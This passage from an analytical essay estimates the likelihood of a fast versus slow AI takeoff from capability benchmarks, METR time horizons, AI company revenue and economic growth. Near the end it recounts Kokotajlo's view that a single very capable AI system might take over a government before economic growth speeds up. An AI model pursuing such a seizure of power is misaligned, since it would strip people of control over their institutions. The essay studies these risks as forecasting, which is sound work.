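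Even if Byrnes is right about the new method, better language models make it less likely that superintelligence will appear in a world that AI has barely changed. AI that is already good at research could find the method sooner, and companies would already be using AI widely when it arrived. Byrnes replies that it hardly matters who makes the discovery, since the jump afterwards would be just as large. That is reasonable if the method needs as little further work as he expects, but AI would still have changed the world more before the jump.

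### What each side should expect

Both sides can state some of their expectations before anyone finds a new method:

| Observation | If a missing method causes a sudden jump | If weaker versions come first |
|---|---|---|
| First important use of a new method | Superintelligence follows within two years | Years of expensive or unreliable versions |
| Adding the method to language models | Little benefit | Useful early gains |
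| Chips needed at first | Few enough for a small team | A large company's data centre |
| Language models running a large business without human help | Never happens | Happens gradually, perhaps with other methods |
| World economy beforehand | Close to its usual growth | Doubles within four years |

Years without a new method are hardly evidence against Byrnes's view, because someone who expects a sudden jump expects to see very little before it. Those years shouldn't count in its favour either. The most important methods so far, transformers and reasoning, had useful early versions and spread to several companies, which is better evidence against a sudden jump. I put the likelihood ratio for a fast takeoff at about 0.8, rather than lower, because a method from outside the current approach could behave differently.

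If a small team used a new learning method to beat the best language models at open-ended research with a thousandth of the computing power, the odds of a fast takeoff relative to a slow one would rise perhaps fivefold. The case for a jump would be weaker if the gains disappeared on other kinds of work. If a language model built a large company from nothing without human help, Byrnes's claim about the limits of language models would be wrong, although AI might by then be improving fast enough for a different kind of takeoff.

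## Do capability and economic trends show acceleration?

A new method can cause a one-time jump in AI capability, while AI that speeds up its own development should cause a lasting increase in the rate of progress. The difference matters for takeoff, but the two look almost the same on a graph for the first few months.

### Telling a jump from a faster trend

A one-time jump in AI ability looks like an acceleration that fades if progress is measured from just before the jump. Suppose an index of AI ability rises by one point a month until a company releases a model six points above the trend, and then goes back to rising by one point a month. Measured from just before the release, the index gains eight points in the first two months, which is four times the old rate. The measured rate falls to twice the old rate after six months, 1.5 times after a year, and 1.25 times after two years. If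 the monthly rate had doubled instead, the ratio would stay at two.

The breakpoint is the date when the new trend starts. Choosing it after seeing the data makes it easy to exaggerate the acceleration, since a line that starts just before a recent jump will be steep.

Epoch AI dated the breakpoint in its Capabilities Index to April 2024. The best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after it as in the two years before. In a follow-up, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. For the index, METR's measure of task length and a set of mathematics benchmarks, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and were improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating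 curves also predicted well, so Epoch couldn't determine a growth rate.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and companies may not have trained their models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so they may be weak evidence about other kinds of work. Still, a fast takeoff could start in AI research, which involves a lot of programming.

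### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR estimates how long each task takes a person, usually by timing people, and has the AI attempt it several times. It then fits a curve for the AI's chance of success against the human time, and the horizon is where the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times, from January:

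| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The later periods contain few models, and the estimated doubling time depends heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its 170 tasks with a revised set of 228, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though most of the models were the same.

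Part of the speed-up may come from measuring AI ability by how long tasks take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models' horizons passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so they would have grown unusually fast even if the models' ability had improved steadily. But growth stayed fast afterwards. The horizon went from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, doubling every 113 days.

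The test works less well for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reported that David Rein of METR warned against reading much into such a noisy estimate. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed older ones less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

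Even so, the 12-hour estimate was a surprise. In January, when the record was about five hours, Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast was much too conservative.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

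*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's records of internal AI use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. Large gaps between kinds of work aren't unusual, since METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. A constant 33-fold gap would matter mainly for timelines. It equals about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmarks by less than two years if horizons double every 131 days. But Naam also finds that from June to October, OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, progress on real research is accelerating less than the benchmarks suggest.

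### The Mythos jump

The estimated acceleration with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, depends heavily on the breakpoint. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog essay, discusses two estimates that Anthropic made with its own version of the capabilities index. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it sped up from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times, but this estimate is based on only two months of progress.

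The essay then calculates that if progress sped up about three times, time horizons would double every month, and by the end of 2026 AI would be completing tasks that take a person more than five years. Its author thought that this was unlikely and that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

A one-time jump could have produced the lower figure without any change in the underlying trend. Judging by Anthropic's graph, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6, when the old trend would have added fewer than 3. That put it about four months ahead of the trend. It came only four and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the four-month lead was enough to nearly double the measured pace.

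A larger training run could explain such a jump. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A company can bring future gains forward this way, but it can't make its models five times larger every few months. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later in the cheaper Opus line, was back on the old trend. Anthropic may also have been catching up with the rest of the industry, because Mythos Preview was roughly on the industry-wide trend on Epoch's public scale. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, so the jump wasn't clear evidence of AI improving AI.

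Later models suggest that the trend also became steeper. By October, a four-month jump alone would have raised the average pace since the previous October to only about 1.3 times the earlier pace, well below METR's estimate of 1.9. Mowshowitz adds that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included newer internal models, whereas a jump's effect on the average should fade over time. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. So progress has continued at roughly the lower of the two rates from April, not at anything close to the 4.28-fold rate.

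The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025 and might be the same change arriving later. On this account, each company sped up once, and the industry isn't moving four times as fast as before 2024. METR's estimate for all developers together, 1.4, suggests that catching up explains some of Anthropic's acceleration but perhaps not all of it. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of computing spending and can no longer grow so quickly.

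In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the faster progress as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. If AI didn't cause the speed-up, something else did, such as research effort producing bigger gains than expected, which would also make a software intelligence explosion more likely. Since METR's result at Anthropic already counts as evidence, the other capability trends add little, perhaps a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favour of a fast takeoff.

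### AI revenue

Economic data could provide a more independent test. In 2023 Christiano proposed looking at how much general AI systems earn before growth becomes explosive. By then they should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year if takeoff is slow and less if it is fast, though people who expect a fast takeoff rarely say how much less. For the sake of argument, Christiano supposed that a fast takeoff could begin at any revenue between $10 million a year, which a team of ten might earn, and $10 trillion, with each tenfold range equally likely.

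That range contains six tenfold increases. Christiano guessed that AI revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023, two increases above the bottom. A fast takeoff would therefore have had a one in three chance of starting before revenue got that far, and a two in three chance of starting later. A slow takeoff was almost certain to start later, so reaching $1 billion favours it by 3 to 2. For annual revenue of R dollars, the likelihood ratio for a fast takeoff is

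(13 − log₁₀ R) ÷ 6

| AI revenue a year, with no takeoff yet | Part of the range passed | Odds favouring a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | One third | 1.5 to 1 |
| $100 billion | Two thirds | 3 to 1 |
| $1 trillion | Five sixths | 6 to 1 |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of roughly $30 billion a year, according to company statements and press reports. Todd calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic have since grown at between those rates, their combined revenue is now between $125 billion and $210 billion a year. This estimate is rough, but the range is narrow enough on a logarithmic scale that the likelihood ratio of a fast takeoff to a slow one is about 0.3 at both ends. That ratio would lower a one in three chance of a fast takeoff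 to about 13 per cent.

Byrnes objected that people who expect a fast takeoff never made this forecast. In Byrnes's view, expecting a fast takeoff no more commits someone to a prediction about AI revenue than believing in plate tectonics does, because the takeoff would come from a different kind of AI. Byrnes added that it had long been obvious that ordinary software could earn more than $1 billion, since translation alone is supposedly a $60 billion industry. Christiano replied that if ordinary AI transforms the world first, the takeoff is slow whatever comes next. Expecting a fast takeoff therefore implies some limit on earlier revenue, even if nobody has stated that limit.

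Both points seem right, so the result depends on where people would have put the limit. If someone had spread the same forecast between $100 billion and $10 trillion, today's revenue would give a ratio of about 0.9 instead of 0.3. I would use 0.8, because early descriptions of a fast takeoff did feature small teams in a largely unchanged world, but few people gave figures.

Revenue growth is also easy to misread. It has risen from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, but Todd points out that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

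### Growth in the whole economy

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate. At that rate, output doubles in about 16 years. Christiano's test requires a doubling in four years, or growth of about 19 per cent a year. The estimate also covers only one strong quarter in one country, and part of the growth came from spending on data centres, which counts towards output whether or not the AI they run is useful.

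Ordinary growth now doesn't rule out very fast growth soon. The two companies' revenue is at most about 0.2 per cent of world output. Suppose it grows fivefold every year, all of it adds to output, and the rest of the economy grows at 3 per cent. World growth would be about 4 per cent in the first year, 7 in the second, 21 in the third and 77 in the fourth. Output would complete its first four-year doubling about five months before its first one-year doubling, so this would barely count as a slow takeoff. If AI revenue grew eightfold a year, the gap would be less than three months. Actual growth would be slower, because much AI revenue replaces other spending and companies can't get enough chips to grow that fast. But the example shows how a smooth trend can leave the economy looking normal until two or three years before it doubles in a single year.

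A slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, would also come with some warning. If world output grows by 3 per cent in each of three years, it has to grow by 83 per cent in the fourth to complete a four-year doubling, and that is almost a one-year doubling already. If AI is going to take over AI research by 2028 and pass human ability in most other work soon afterwards, a slow takeoff would therefore require growth well above normal quite soon. The combination of rapid AI progress and ordinary economic growth is perhaps 1.2 times as likely if the takeoff will be fast as if it will be slow, which roughly cancels the evidence from revenue.

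### Change that comes before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks people rely too much on GDP to judge takeoff speed. He is more concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and argues that this could easily come before growth speeds up. Speeding up the whole economy requires automating a great many jobs with AI that is cheaper than people, then building factories and replacing established firms. But taking over a government might require only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Companies or governments might also keep their best AI for themselves, and persuasive AI might make it harder for people to agree on what to do.

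Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. This is good evidence that power can shift long before GDP reflects it. But anyone counting ships, ports and cargoes would have noticed the shift much earlier, so the example is a stronger argument against relying on GDP than against using economic data in general.

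Several narrower figures could give earlier warning about AI:

- Chip rental prices usually fall by about 30 per cent a year, but Todd reports that they rose by 30 per cent over four months in early 2026. If AI could do the work of skilled people, companies would bid up the chips it runs on. Todd guesses that the price of an hour on a leading chip, then about $2, could rise towards a typical white-collar wage of $50.

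- The share of computing power that AI companies use for their own research would help to reveal a takeoff that revenue misses. A company that found its AI more valuable as a researcher than as a product might sell less of it, so its revenue could stall just as its progress accelerated.

- Total spending on AI may be more reliable than revenue, as Christiano noted, because revenue depends on whether companies sell AI to each other or use it internally.

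The odds of a fast takeoff relative to a slow one would perhaps triple if chip prices rose several-fold, AI companies moved most of their computing power from serving customers to research, and world economic growth stayed near 3 per cent a year. Those odds would fall by at least the same factor if the world economy grew 10 per cent a year for two years while AI still could not run research by itself.
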